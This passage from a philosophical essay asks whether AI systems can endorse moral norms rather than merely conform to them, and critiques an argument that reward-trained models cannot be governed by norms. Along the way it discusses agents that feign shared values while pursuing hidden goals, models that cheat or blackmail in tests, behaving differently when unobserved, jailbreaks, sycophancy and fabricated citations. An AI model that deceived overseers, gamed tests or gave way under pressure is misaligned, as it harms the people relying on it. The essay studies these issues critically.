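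On Hart's account, someone can accept a rule out of habit, self-interest or a wish to do as others do, without ever questioning it, so long as she uses it as a standard. Christine Korsgaard asked for more in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She pointed out that a person who feels an urge can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. The urge becomes a reason only if it survives this scrutiny, which Korsgaard called reflective endorsement. The result depends on how the person sees herself. A counsellor tempted to tell a client's story at a dinner party may decide that she could not respect a counsellor who did that.

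Hart's evidence that people accept a rule came partly from how they talk, for example when they say "ought" or admit that a criticism is fair. This evidence is much weaker for a language model, because its training text contains many people talking that way. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, describes a similar mistake that dog owners often make when they take a dog's guilty look to mean that it knows it did wrong. Studies have found that dogs give the look when they expect a scolding, whether or not they have done anything. A model that writes "I should not have said that" may likewise be responding to an annoyed user.

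Fleig-Goldstein therefore separates conforming to a norm from adhering to it. A system conforms if its behaviour matches the norm, but adherence also requires commitment to it. Someone committed to confidentiality can still let a name slip when she is tired, while someone else may keep every name secret only because nobody has offered her money for one.

The political philosopher Luise Müller thinks some AI agents already exploit this gap. Her paper *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity* considers agents that pretend to share people's values while secretly pursuing a different agenda. To pretend convincingly, an agent must know the norms well enough to work out which behaviour will reassure people. Müller concludes that such agents may have become morally competent, but that their competence is "fickle" about the authority of moral standards. She calls this the hard problem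 of moral normativity. However, an agent that only pretends to accept some norms may still endorse others. A resistance fighter who lies to the secret police, for example, rejects their norms because she holds different ones.

### An agent that can accept a norm can reject it

In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) calls machines that endorse moral rules "certainly conceivable" and asks what would follow if somebody built one. His example is a robot at a military base whose drunken co-worker, Frank, is blocking a doorway. The robot believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway but would be morally impermissible. To endorse this moral belief, the robot must also believe that the moral belief is valid and should guide its action even when that does not serve its own plans. If the robot held back only because it feared being dismantled, it would lack this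 further belief. By "belief" Podschwadek means a state that does in the robot what beliefs do in people, and he takes no position on whether such a robot would feel anything.

His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine deserves moral praise only if it endorses the moral rules it follows. Fear of punishment and fixed programming do not count.
2. To endorse a rule, a machine must be able to examine its own moral beliefs and decide whether they are good reasons for action.
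3. A machine that can do this can also decide that they are not.
4. So any machine that could deserve moral praise could also turn against morality.

Podschwadek thinks a capable machine might have good reasons to give moral reasons less weight or abandon them entirely. Moral rules conflict with one another and leave many situations uncovered, and the machine would probably notice this eventually. It might respond by improving the rules or improvising, but it might also turn away from morality. A manufacturer could try to prevent this by stopping the machine from reflecting on its moral beliefs. Podschwadek doubts that this is technically possible, and says that such a machine would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good.

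Susan Wolf would reject his link between praise and the ability to do otherwise, since she requires that ability only for blame. A kind woman may find it unthinkable to taser a drunken colleague, and nobody thinks less of her for that. If Wolf is right, a machine that was unable to reject its norms could still deserve praise, as long as good reasons kept it to them.

Conflict between moral rules is also a doubtful reason to give them up. Ross's duties keep their weight when they conflict, so if a counselling assistant had to choose between keeping the client's secret and protecting the woman, the conflict would give it no reason to reject either duty. Podschwadek's worry applies better to a machine that treated its rules as able to settle every case.

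His argument still leaves a clinic with a difficult choice. An assistant that can examine its norms might refuse an unjust instruction from the clinic, but the same ability would let it refuse a just one. His argument shows that both are possible, but not how often either would happen.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) objected to autonomous weapons. They granted that a robot might one day make decisions as good as a human soldier's, or better, but argued that it could not make them for the right reasons, because it would lack consciousness, practical wisdom, and the intuitions that people use to test and adjust their principles.

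Traditional thinking about war supports part of this, since it requires those who fight to have a right intention. Suppose a soldier enlisted because he wanted to kill people, but shoots only lawful targets. Most of us would find him disturbing, although a decent soldier would have shot the same people. A machine has no bad motive, but if it acts for no reason at all, it is more like a landmine. The usual complaint about landmines is that they cannot tell a soldier from a child, and that would not apply to a machine that could. One could still object that a person deserves to have somebody weigh her life before ending it. This objection is about respect for the victim, so improving the machine's decisions would not answer it.

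Behdadi and Munthe object that Purves and colleagues seem to assume what they need to prove. Practical wisdom and the adjustment of beliefs to one another can both be understood as dispositions to respond in certain ways, and Purves and colleagues would need a separate argument to show that a machine could not have them. Behdadi and Munthe find the claim about consciousness harder to dismiss.

Other critics say that a machine's reasons are not its own because its designers put them there. In 2006 the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems will always be the products of human decisions, however independently they behave. Thomas Powers replied in 2013 that parents give a child its DNA and its early lessons, and that one could call both instructions from outside. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that a condition strict enough to exclude machines because somebody designed them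 would exclude people too. Podschwadek likewise thinks that a machine might learn norms much as children do, first obeying because others demand it and later endorsing the rules.

This reply shows that people can make a norm they were taught their own, but not that any machine has done so. Also, a developer can retrain an assistant whenever it likes, whereas a counsellor's mother cannot rewrite her grown daughter's views on confidentiality. An assistant's present norms may therefore be a poor guide to next month's. They could still be its own today, just as a woman whom kidnappers could brainwash still holds her values until they do it.

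### Having a life at stake

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man named Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another decade in reduced health. Adam consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Sparrow finds this shallow. It would not be shallow for Adam to let an app work out his mortgage payments, because it makes no difference who does the sum. But he cannot hand over the decision about his father in that way, and if he comes to regret it, the remorse will be his.

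Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues roughly as follows:

1. A moral decision is always a decision for a particular person, who may later feel remorse about it.
2. Talk of remorse makes sense only for a being whose life guilt could blight, and whose face and body could show whether its remorse was real.
3. Machines have no such lives or bodies.
4. So no machine ever faces a moral decision of its own.

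He also claims that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, so a remark that is profound from a wise friend can be banal when printed on a tea towel. He thinks machines cannot stand behind their words in this way. He limits his conclusion to the foreseeable future, but says he struggles to imagine a machine to which it would not apply.

Adam's failure does not show that the app reasoned badly, because he would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise aunt and done whatever she said without thinking. Sparrow also accepts that anyone can usefully explain a theory or point out a neglected consideration, because the value of such advice does not depend on its source. An assistant that points out the danger to the woman in the counselling case would therefore have contributed something, even though it has no life history.

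Sparrow further claims that nobody could tell a wise machine from a foolish one. But over many cases, an assistant that raises the alarm when someone is in danger behaves differently from one that raises it whenever a client swears, so a clinic can find out which kind it has. He could answer that this is only reliability, which is what we want from a mechanic. Reliability may be most of what matters to a clinic deciding whether to let an assistant screen messages. It would matter less to a client who asks whether to confess an affair to his wife and wants to hear from somebody who has lived through it.

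Sparrow's condition about faces and bodies is harder to defend. People recognise remorse in letters, and in friends whose faces are paralysed. Sparrow might say that we understand these cases because we know what human lives are like, but his argument would then depend on having a human life rather than a face. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees with Sparrow that ethics is too complex for anyone to take moral machines for granted, but disputes some of his premises, draws different intuitions from his examples, and remains cautiously optimistic.

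### Whether a machine must feel

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack many of the capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, turns this into a general argument. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a human moral agent would but has no experiences. It gives to charity and apologises, and feels nothing while it does so. Carissa Véliz thinks algorithms resemble such creatures in some of what they do, and that neither can be a moral agent:

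1. To act for a moral reason, one must care about whatever makes it a reason.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Suppose somebody asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to that reason if it has never felt pain. In her view, an algorithm's "values" would at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* similarly describes moral judgements as "where thought becomes practical".

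Some of Véliz's supporting claims are out of date. In 2021 she wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. As Fleig-Goldstein points out, people can now often influence a language model by reasoning with it. Véliz could reply that the model still does not appreciate the reasons, but her case would then have to rest on its lack of feeling rather than on an inability to respond to arguments.

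Véliz also predicts that machines without feelings will fail in situations nobody foresaw. A machine programmed not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but she expects the machine to fail again in the next new situation. This prediction can be tested. If a machine without feelings could tell suffering from crying in a wide range of new cases, it would not need feelings to make that distinction, although it might still need them to care about it.

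Véliz cites psychopaths to show that intelligence is not enough, since they can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so by her definition they are sentient. The example therefore suggests that sentience is not sufficient for acting on moral reasons, and leaves open whether it is necessary. Human cases cannot settle that question, because no person has learned to talk and make decisions without ever feeling anything. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, so people can understand much that they have not experienced themselves. She thinks this understanding has to start from some experience, which her opponents deny.

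A 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, is relevant to this dispute. They found patterns of activity inside one of the company's models that represent the concepts of particular emotions. Each pattern appeared in many contexts where that emotion was relevant. The patterns also affected what the model did, including its preferences and how often it flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. The researchers called these effects "functional emotions" and said they do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

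That caution is justified. Keeping track of emotions helps a model predict human writing, because a frightened character says different things from a calm one. We should therefore expect it to form patterns that represent emotions whether or not it feels anything, just as a novelist can use her idea of a character's terror to write his dialogue without being afraid herself. The study does suggest that something inside the model plays part of the role that emotions play in people, by influencing behaviour. But some of that influence was towards blackmail, so it is not evidence that the model cares about anyone.

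### Looking for commitment from outside

If we could describe endorsement by what it does, we could test for it without first settling whether machines feel. Fleig-Goldstein proposes a way to do this, starting from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that a person committed to a norm is prepared to criticise herself when she falls short of it and to try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein tests for what he calls meta-reflection, the ability to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. A limit can be anything that makes a goal harder to reach, such as hunger, a short memory or a misleading prompt. The tester chooses a goal, changes the limits, and sees whether the system adjusts its methods to keep pursuing the goal.

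Two starving vegans on a desert island might both eat meat, one believing that this is wrong and the other believing that the norm has an exception for survival. To tell them apart, Fleig-Goldstein suggests strengthening their willpower. The first might then refuse the meat, while the second would still eat it because she thinks the norm allows it. Developers could apply the same test to an assistant that gives up a client's secret after two hours of pestering. If it keeps the secret once they improve its memory for long conversations, it was trying to keep the secret all along but was limited by its memory.

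The method also allows some comparisons of strength. Suppose assistant A reveals secrets only to people who pose as police officers, and assistant B reveals them to those people and also to anyone who poses as the client's wife. A is more strongly committed, because its breaking points are a proper subset of B's:

{police} ⊂ {police, wife}.

If assistant C gives in only to people who pose as doctors, the method cannot rank C against A, because neither set contains the other.

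Fleig-Goldstein argues that language models already have limited commitments of this kind. GPT-3 would accept a user's false correction that 3 + 3 = 7, while GPT-4, released in 2023, kept to 6. A sceptic could say that GPT-4 only had a stronger habit of answering 6. Fleig-Goldstein replies that commitment comes in degrees and has no sharp lower boundary. He accepts that a toaster that fetched its own bread, and ordered more when it ran out, would be committed to toasting. He would even allow that a stream flowing round rocks might show a very weak form of commitment. But a method that counts the stream is measuring persistence, because a stream does not take anything as a reason.

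A similar difficulty arises for a machine that recycles only so that people will trust it, and that plans to deceive them later. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a real but limited commitment to recycling. Podschwadek would deny that the machine endorses recycling, because it values recycling only as a means. A tester could still detect much of the difference between this machine and one that endorses recycling by removing the advantage, since the machine has no reason to recycle once there is nobody left to deceive. Plato used the same idea in the story of the Ring of Gyges, whose wearer becomes invisible and can do wrong without being caught. But a tester can remove only the advantages she has thought of. Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that we can only infer what a system will do in untested conditions, and says that the same is true of our friends.

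### Who answers for the decision

Behdadi and Munthe would set the question of agency aside. They compare including machines in practices of responsibility to the way parents hold a child responsible for more of what it does as it grows. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* applies a similar approach to the military. A robot that has to tell friend from foe will sometimes make mistakes, so it should be able to understand human blame and respond to it. Similarly, the clinic's psychologist might tell the assistant that it should have called her on Thursday, and the assistant might call the next time. Such corrections would be useful whether or not the assistant felt ashamed.

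Blame also leads to punishment and compensation. Véliz warns that locking up a robot that values nothing would be only a show, which might distract from the people who designed and deployed it and let them escape blame. According to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), most critics have concluded that a human being must always be responsible for what machines do. A clinic can accept this and still correct its assistant, as long as it does not treat the correction as a substitute for its own liability.

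Behdadi and Munthe admit that it will be hard to decide whom to include. A criterion that excludes machines may also exclude some people who should be included, and broadening it to include all those people may admit machines that should be excluded. Requiring only sentience would include every person concerned and, if Véliz is right, no machines, but it would also include mice. Adding a test of understanding to exclude mice would again risk excluding some people.

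### What endorsement would change

Endorsing a norm might make no visible difference to how an assistant ordinarily behaves. Suppose a clinic uses two AI assistants, one that endorses confidentiality and one that merely predicts that staff will object to leaks. Both keep a client's secret while staff monitor their conversations. If the clinic stops recording those conversations, only the first assistant still has its reason to keep the secret. To test for this difference, a tester has to make the assistant believe that nobody is watching, which becomes harder as systems get better at recognising tests.

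The two assistants would also respond differently if the clinic's norms got worse. If the manager started selling transcripts to an advertiser and praising staff who helped, the predicting assistant would update its estimate of what people at the clinic approve of, and help too. The endorsing assistant could object, because it would judge the new practice by a standard it already held. Such criticism is part of Hart's internal point of view, and norm inference from rebukes leaves it out. If the endorsing assistant leaked a name itself, it would have a reason to report the leak even if nobody was likely to find out.

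Endorsing a norm would not make it a good one. Wolf's JoJo endorses his own cruelty and would act on it whether or not anyone was watching. Endorsement also would not provide the skill to apply a norm or weigh it against others. An assistant might endorse confidentiality as a rule without exceptions, keep it when nobody was checking, and resist every attempt to change its mind. It would then keep the client's secret on Thursday night, so nobody would warn the woman.

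## The view that optimisation rules competence out

A newer argument against machine competence starts from how engineers train language models and does not rely on feelings, bodies or human lives. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that norms cannot govern a system trained to maximise a score, however capable it becomes. She sets consciousness aside as a question nobody can settle by observation. The paper is a single-author preprint and makes the very strong claim that the obstacle is mathematical and no advance in the same kind of training could remove it.

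As an example, she compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both may yield the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth, which she can keep or break. Sarma thinks language models are like the recording. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. On Sarma's account, ChatGPT produced the kind of confident, well-formatted answer that its training had favoured, and it neither lied nor malfunctioned. In her view, the lawyers' mistake was to treat it as a witness.

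Put in steps, the argument is:

1. Norms govern a system only if it treats some limits as ones that no gain can justify crossing.
2. The system must also be able to stop what it is doing when it is about to cross such a limit.
3. Training by reward puts all values on one scale, and the trained system always produces whatever scores highest on it.
4. On one scale, enough of one value can always pay for a breach of another, and a system that always produces its best-scoring output never stops.
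5. So norms cannot govern any system trained by reward.

Sarma calls the first condition "incommensurability" and the second "apophatic responsiveness", from a Greek word for denial. She holds that anything that met both would be a genuine agent, whether a brain, a machine or an institution.

### The alarm

The second condition rests on an argument about monitoring. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing power, so its attention will sometimes lapse and its short cuts will sometimes cause errors. It therefore needs a way to detect faults in its own processing. If the monitor works by inference, it relies on the capacity that may be failing. A second monitor would have to check the first, a third the second, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that the monitor must work without inference. She compares it to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove,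 and to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs.

But alarms that don't reason can fail too. People with nerve damage burn their hands, and timers break. If a reasoning monitor needs another monitor to check it, it is hard to see why a reflex doesn't. In practice, an imperfect monitor is good enough if it tends to fail on different occasions from the thing it watches. If the clinic's counselling assistant misses one threat in 20, and a separate program independently misses one in 20, both will miss only one in 400.

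This alarm is also in tension with Sarma's insistence that norms are sensitive to context and that no finite list of rules can capture them. A hot stove is hot in every context, but "I'll wait outside her office on Friday" is a threat from the client in the counselling case and a kindness from a husband with an umbrella, so detecting the threat requires interpreting the words. Sarma could reply that experienced people do this without inference, as when a nurse sees at a glance that a patient is in trouble. That seems right, but the nurse learned to do this through training, and a neural network that flags a message in a single pass doesn't go through a chain of reasoning either. The second condition therefore doesn't exclude such networks unless something about reward does.

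### What one score is supposed to do

Sarma argues that a reward model has to compress accuracy, politeness and safety into one number, because the standard training method needs a single number to improve. If accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score and pleasing the user adds 10, the model tells the truth. But if a falsehood would please the user enough to add 101 points, she says, the model will tell it, because pleasing the user could always outweigh accuracy if it added enough points.

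She makes the same point about stopping. A system that always picks the best-scoring output treats a forbidden act as just an output with a low score. It moves on to the next best one and never stops on the grounds that continuing would be wrong.

Developers have tried several remedies, but Sarma thinks none of them helps. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only makes refusal one more weight among others, and she takes "jailbreaks", prompts that users write to get round a model's refusals, as proof that other weights can override it. Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, feeds those judgements into the same single score. A safety filter that blocks certain outputs controls the model from outside, as does GRACE, a 2026 design that keeps moral reasoning in a separate module. She also does not expect the missing capacity to emerge in larger models.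 She thinks it would be a contradiction for limits that can't be traded off to emerge from a process that trades everything off, whereas there is no contradiction in water being liquid when its individual molecules are not.

### What the trained model computes

The third step is the weakest, because it moves from how engineers train a model to what the model does when it answers. Engineers use the reward model during training, but it doesn't normally run when a client writes to the clinic's assistant. The assistant computes only probabilities for the next token, which are not sums of points for accuracy and points for pleasing people.

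A lift manufacturer might test a thousand designs for an emergency brake, give each a single score that combines safety, cost and noise, and build the one with the highest score. The finished brake grips the rail when the lift falls too fast. It does not weigh the passengers' lives against the noise, although the manufacturer did when choosing the design.

The same can happen with habits that a model acquires in training. Suppose one version of the assistant alerts the duty psychologist whenever a client threatens a named person, while another does so unless the client pleads hard enough. If the reward model gives the first version an average of 8.1 and the second 7.9, training will favour the first, which alerts the psychologist however hard the client pleads. If the raters had been more sympathetic to pleading, training might have favoured the second. A single score therefore helps determine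 which habit a model learns, but the habit itself need not involve a trade-off.

Sarma writes that a trained habit is "by definition, a weighted component of the reward function". But the reward function scores answers and the habit produces them, so a definition cannot make them the same thing. She might reply that the model does choose each word by comparing numbers. A judge's ruling also comes down to one word or another, but that doesn't show that the judge reached it by trading justice against convenience.

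Her description fits some systems better. Developers sometimes have a model write, say, sixteen answers and use a reward model to pick the one with the highest score. Such a system does compare scores when it answers, so it matters whether a score can represent a limit.

Whether a model can stop is a simpler question. It can output a marker that ends its turn, and developers can also let it close a session or phone a colleague. If the client asks for the woman's home address, the model can also output "I won't help you find her." Sarma would say that the model refuses only because refusing scored best, so it has not really halted. But she requires that detecting a limit trigger the stop, and if recognising the danger to the woman is what makes a refusal almost certain, then detection has triggered it. The refusal might still give way under pressure, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

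### Whether a penalty can act as a limit

A system that compares scores can still keep to a limit, as long as the other values on the scale have a ceiling. Suppose selling a client's secrets lowers the assistant's score by 60 points, and everything it could gain by the sale, such as money for the clinic or praise from the manager, adds at most 50. The sale then scores no better than 50 − 60 = −10, while refusing scores 0, so the assistant will refuse any offer, however large. Sarma's example works only because the user's satisfaction can rise past 100.

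Philosophers have used the same device to explain how a life could matter more than any number of mild headaches. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, gives saving a life a value of 10 and has each additional headache cured add less than the one before, so that the total approaches 10 but never reaches it. Smith points out in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that the device makes equally painful headaches count unequally. If one headache has a value of −1, two have −1½ and three −1¾, the total never reaches −2, which can then be the value of a death. But the second person's headache counts half as much as the first person's, and the third person's a quarter as much.

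The difficulty returns when a breach is possible but not certain. A 10 per cent chance of exposing the client carries an expected penalty of 0.1 × 60 = 6 points, so a gain of 7 outweighs it. For the full gain of 50, the assistant would accept even an 80 per cent chance, since 0.8 × 60 is only 48. A penalty of 5,000 would deter the assistant from risks down to one in 100, and a penalty of 500,000 from risks down to one in 10,000, but no finite penalty would deter it from every risk.

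An infinite penalty would, but it is useless because it treats large and small risks alike. Smith imagines a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has infinite disvalue, so does any chance of one, and the theory therefore ranks the three drugs equally. Sarma also rejects infinite penalties, as mathematically unstable.

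A limit may not need to hold for every risk. Lee-Stronach describes a charity whose mosquito nets are almost all defective, so that a donation has a 1 per cent chance of saving a life. If a life is worth 10, the donation has an expected value of 0.1, while giving the money to a charity that reliably cures headaches is worth about 5. He thinks it reasonable to choose to cure the headaches here, and still to refuse to let anyone die for the sake of headaches when the death is certain. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) uses ordinary expected utility theory to defend the view that some moral considerations outweigh any number of lesser ones. Lazar thus defends the idea that such limits are compatible with a single scale.

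Their method also leaves open whether past gains count towards the total. Lee-Stronach imagines that the donor who chose the headaches receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count, curing more adds only about 0.001, so the 1 per cent chance of saving a life is now the better option. If they don't count, curing headaches is better again. A developer who capped an assistant's gains would similarly have to decide whether the cap applied to each day or to all days together. If it applied to each day, one breach that brought in 50 points a day would soon outweigh a penalty of 60.

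Another way to protect a limit is to use a *lexicographic* ordering, which ranks options as a dictionary ranks words. The system compares options on safety first, and on helpfulness only if they tie. Sarma replies that the system must at some point have enough safety and turn to helpfulness, and that this threshold reveals how much helpfulness it would trade for safety. But a strict lexicographic ordering has no threshold, because any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in helpfulness.

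In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that when the values are continuous, no single number can represent such an ordering at all. Let safety and helpfulness each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that some function *u* gave every combination a number in the right order. At each level of safety *s*, the most helpful option would score higher than the least helpful:

*u*(*s*, 1) > *u*(*s*, 0).

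There would be a gap between these two numbers. Gaps for different levels of safety could not overlap, because every safer option ranks above every less safe one. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains, so there would be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. So no such function exists, and the ordering cannot be based on a hidden common scale.

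Computers store only finitely many values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Yet this makes things worse for Sarma's argument. If safety runs from 0 to 10 in whole points and helpfulness from 0 to 99, the score

100 × safety + helpfulness

ranks the options lexicographically. One point of safety adds 100, and helpfulness can never add more than 99. Everything is on one scale, and still no amount of helpfulness buys a point of safety.

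She is closer to the truth about what engineers would do in practice. If they measured safety finely, an assistant that always put safety first would hardly speak, because silence is nearly always a little safer. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argued that theories that always put one consideration first risk becoming absurdly demanding, irrelevant to real decisions, or paradoxical. Engineers would therefore treat two answers as equally safe if the difference fell within some margin, and the assistant would give up that much safety to be more helpful. People do much the same, as when a clinic accepts some risk of a leak in order to keep notes.

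### Comparing without a common scale

Untradeable limits suit prohibitions, such as the rule that the assistant should not help the client find the woman's address, whatever he offers. They are much less suited to the conflict in the counselling case. If confidentiality were an untradeable limit, the assistant would have to let the woman come to harm. If protecting her were one too, the assistant would cross a limit whatever it did. An alarm that made it halt would not help, because halting would keep the client's secret and leave the woman unprotected.

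Sarma explains norms partly by Dworkin's distinction between rules and principles, but Dworkin's principles have weight and can be outweighed by other principles, and Ross's pro tanto duties can be outweighed too. To decide that the danger to the woman outweighs the promise, the assistant has to compare them. Sarma could answer that only certain limits must be untradeable and that an agent may weigh everything else. That position is more plausible, but her first condition would then have nothing to do with weighing, which is most of what the assistant has to do on Thursday night.

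An agent can weigh two duties without measuring them in the same units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two uses of "incommensurable". Some philosophers, including Ruth Chang, have used it for values that can be ranked but not measured on a common scale. For example, oatmeal may be better than cereal for breakfast without being better by any particular amount. Others, including Joseph Raz, use it only for values that cannot even be ranked. The assistant can still judge that the woman's safety matters more here than the client's privacy if the two are incommensurable in Chang's sense, but not if they are incommensurable in Raz's.

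Sarma means something different from both. A life ranks above a headache, so the two are not incommensurable in Raz's sense, yet many people think that no number of headaches outweighs a life. If two values could not be ranked, there would be no reason to treat one as a limit on the other.

Raz bases his view that some options cannot be ranked on the small-improvement argument. Suppose a client asks the assistant whether to stay near his ageing parents or take a job abroad, and after long thought he finds neither better. If the options were equal, another £500 a year in salary should make the job better. It doesn't, so they were not equal. Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, Chang argued in 2002 for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*, and John Broome has argued that incommensurability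 is a form of vagueness. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang distinguishes options on a par from options that cannot be compared at all. On her view, the client can compare staying with leaving, even though neither is better and they are not equal.

A single number for each option cannot represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If a reward model gave both of the client's options a score of 3, it would predict that raters would choose each half the time. If the extra salary raised the job's score to 3.2, it would predict that they would choose the job about 55 per cent of the time. The small improvement would break a tie in the model's scores, although the client does not consider the options tied.

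Chang criticised AI design on these grounds in a 2021 column for the New Statesman. She wrote that there is "no meterstick of human values", and that AI systems are built on the mistaken assumption that one of two options must be better unless they are equally good. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she holds that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value. She wants developers to make AI systems recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, who can settle them by committing to one option.

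So putting everything on one scale does lose something, though not what Sarma says, and the loss looks less permanent than she thinks. The reward model scores the assistant's answers, and one possible answer is that neither life is better and the client will have to decide which he wants to make his own. Raters could prefer that answer, and the reward model could give it the highest score.

### Reward in human brains

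Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring whatever left more descendants, and people also learn from reward throughout their lives. If optimisation excludes norms, it might seem to exclude them in people too. Sarma replies that selection does not control what a brain does from moment to moment. It produced mechanisms that now operate whether or not they serve reproduction. Evolutionary psychologists say that people execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Sugar helped people's ancestors to survive, and people still crave it even where it shortens their lives. Some of these mechanisms, in the front of the brain, let a person override an urge. She says that even an executive obsessed with earnings therefore has the capacity to stop before doing something wrong, whether or not he uses it.

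This reply is good, but a defender of language models can use it too. Training shaped the network by favouring whatever scored well, but the network then runs by its own logic, without calculating a score. A model that flatters a user who asked for harsh criticism may be following a habit that once earned reward, like a person who reaches for a third doughnut. Sarma says that maximising an objective "exhaustively" determines everything a language model does, whereas selection does not determine everything a brain does. But she needs to prove this, and the history of the two systems doesn't prove it.

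Some neuroscientists describe everything the brain does as reducing a single quantity called free energy. Sarma answers that one can redescribe any behaviour this way, even self-sacrifice, and that doing so shows only how flexible the language of optimisation is. If so, describing a language model as an optimiser does not show that it lacks limits either.

Brains and language models differ in ways that could matter. A child learns for decades from hunger, pain, affection and other people's anger, while developers often finish a model with a comparatively short period of training on one score. This may make a person's limits sturdier, but the difference would be one of degree, and Sarma thinks a system either has the capacity for norms or lacks it entirely.

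### Sycophancy, fabrication and jailbreaks as evidence

Sarma sees three well-known faults of language models as symptoms of their design. She attributes *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, to trading truth for approval. In unfaithful reasoning, a model's stated reasons did not lead to its conclusion. She argues that this happens because the same process generates the reasons and the conclusion, optimising both for the highest score. She attributes fabrication, as in the *Mata* case, to the lack of an alarm that would stop the system when it had no evidence.

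Studies from 2022 and 2023 that she cites found that models trained on human feedback often agree with users' false statements. This is good evidence that such training can teach a model to please people at the expense of the truth. An ordinary explanation is that raters like people who agree with them, so the reward model learned to score agreement highly. In that case, the raters' preferences caused the problem, and different raters or instructions might reduce it. The problem also does not seem inevitable, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback and it still did not accept a user's incorrect sum.

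Whether a model fabricates answers also depends on the scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model does best to guess however little it knows. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is above 0.75. A model trained on the second scheme would have reason to stop and say "I don't know" where one trained on the first would invent a case. It would also need to know roughly how likely it was to be right, which models may be bad at, but being trained on a single score does not prevent it from stopping.

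People flatter their managers, invent reasons for what they have already decided, and sincerely remember things that never happened. Sarma says that such failures are violations in people, who could have done better, but mathematical necessities in machines. The failures look alike in both, so they cannot be evidence for that difference. She also holds that good behaviour by a machine is no evidence against her view, because a better optimiser would be a better mimic. If that is right, bad behaviour cannot do much to support her view, which then depends almost entirely on the formal argument.

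A more modest version of her view makes testable predictions, one of which is that each fix will be local. She expects that a model that has learned not to invent legal citations will still invent medical records. Researchers could train a model not to fabricate, using only legal examples, and then measure how often it fabricates in medicine. If the training also reduced fabrication in medicine, the model would have learned something more general than a list of forbidden outputs.

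Jailbreaks may work by deceiving a model or by outweighing its limits, much as a robber might get past a bank guard with a convincing police uniform or a £10,000 bribe. Some disguise a harmful request, for instance by putting it into code, so that the model may not recognise that a limit applies. Others set the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. Only jailbreaks that outweigh a limit the model has recognised support the view that it will trade off its limits against other goals.

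A clinic could test whether a large enough offer would get the assistant to break the limit. Testers posing as the client would ask for the woman's address many times, raising the offer each time, from a compliment to a large donation to the clinic. Suppose the assistant gave out the address for 1 per cent of the small offers, 10 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the largest. That would suggest that a large enough offer could outweigh the limit. If it gave out the address 1 per cent of the time whatever the offer, and mostly when the testers had disguised the request, that would look more like an occasional failure to recognise that the limit applied. An offer larger than any tested might still work, but the same is true of a human counsellor whom nobody has tried to bribe.

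## The view that reasons and priorities must be written in

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a machine can weigh principles reliably only if people write down which reasons it must consider and which of them take priority. In their view, a clinic should not have to offer its assistant ever larger bribes to find out how much weight it gives to its limits. If the priorities were written down and the assistant kept the client's secret on Thursday night, the duty psychologist could look up on Friday which reason had prevailed, and change the order of priority if it was wrong. With a language model alone, she could only ask for an explanation, which might bear little relation to what the model had computed. Supporters have tried to obtain the reasons from ethicists' verdicts on cases, an overseer's corrections and moral theory.

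### Learning priorities from ethicists' verdicts

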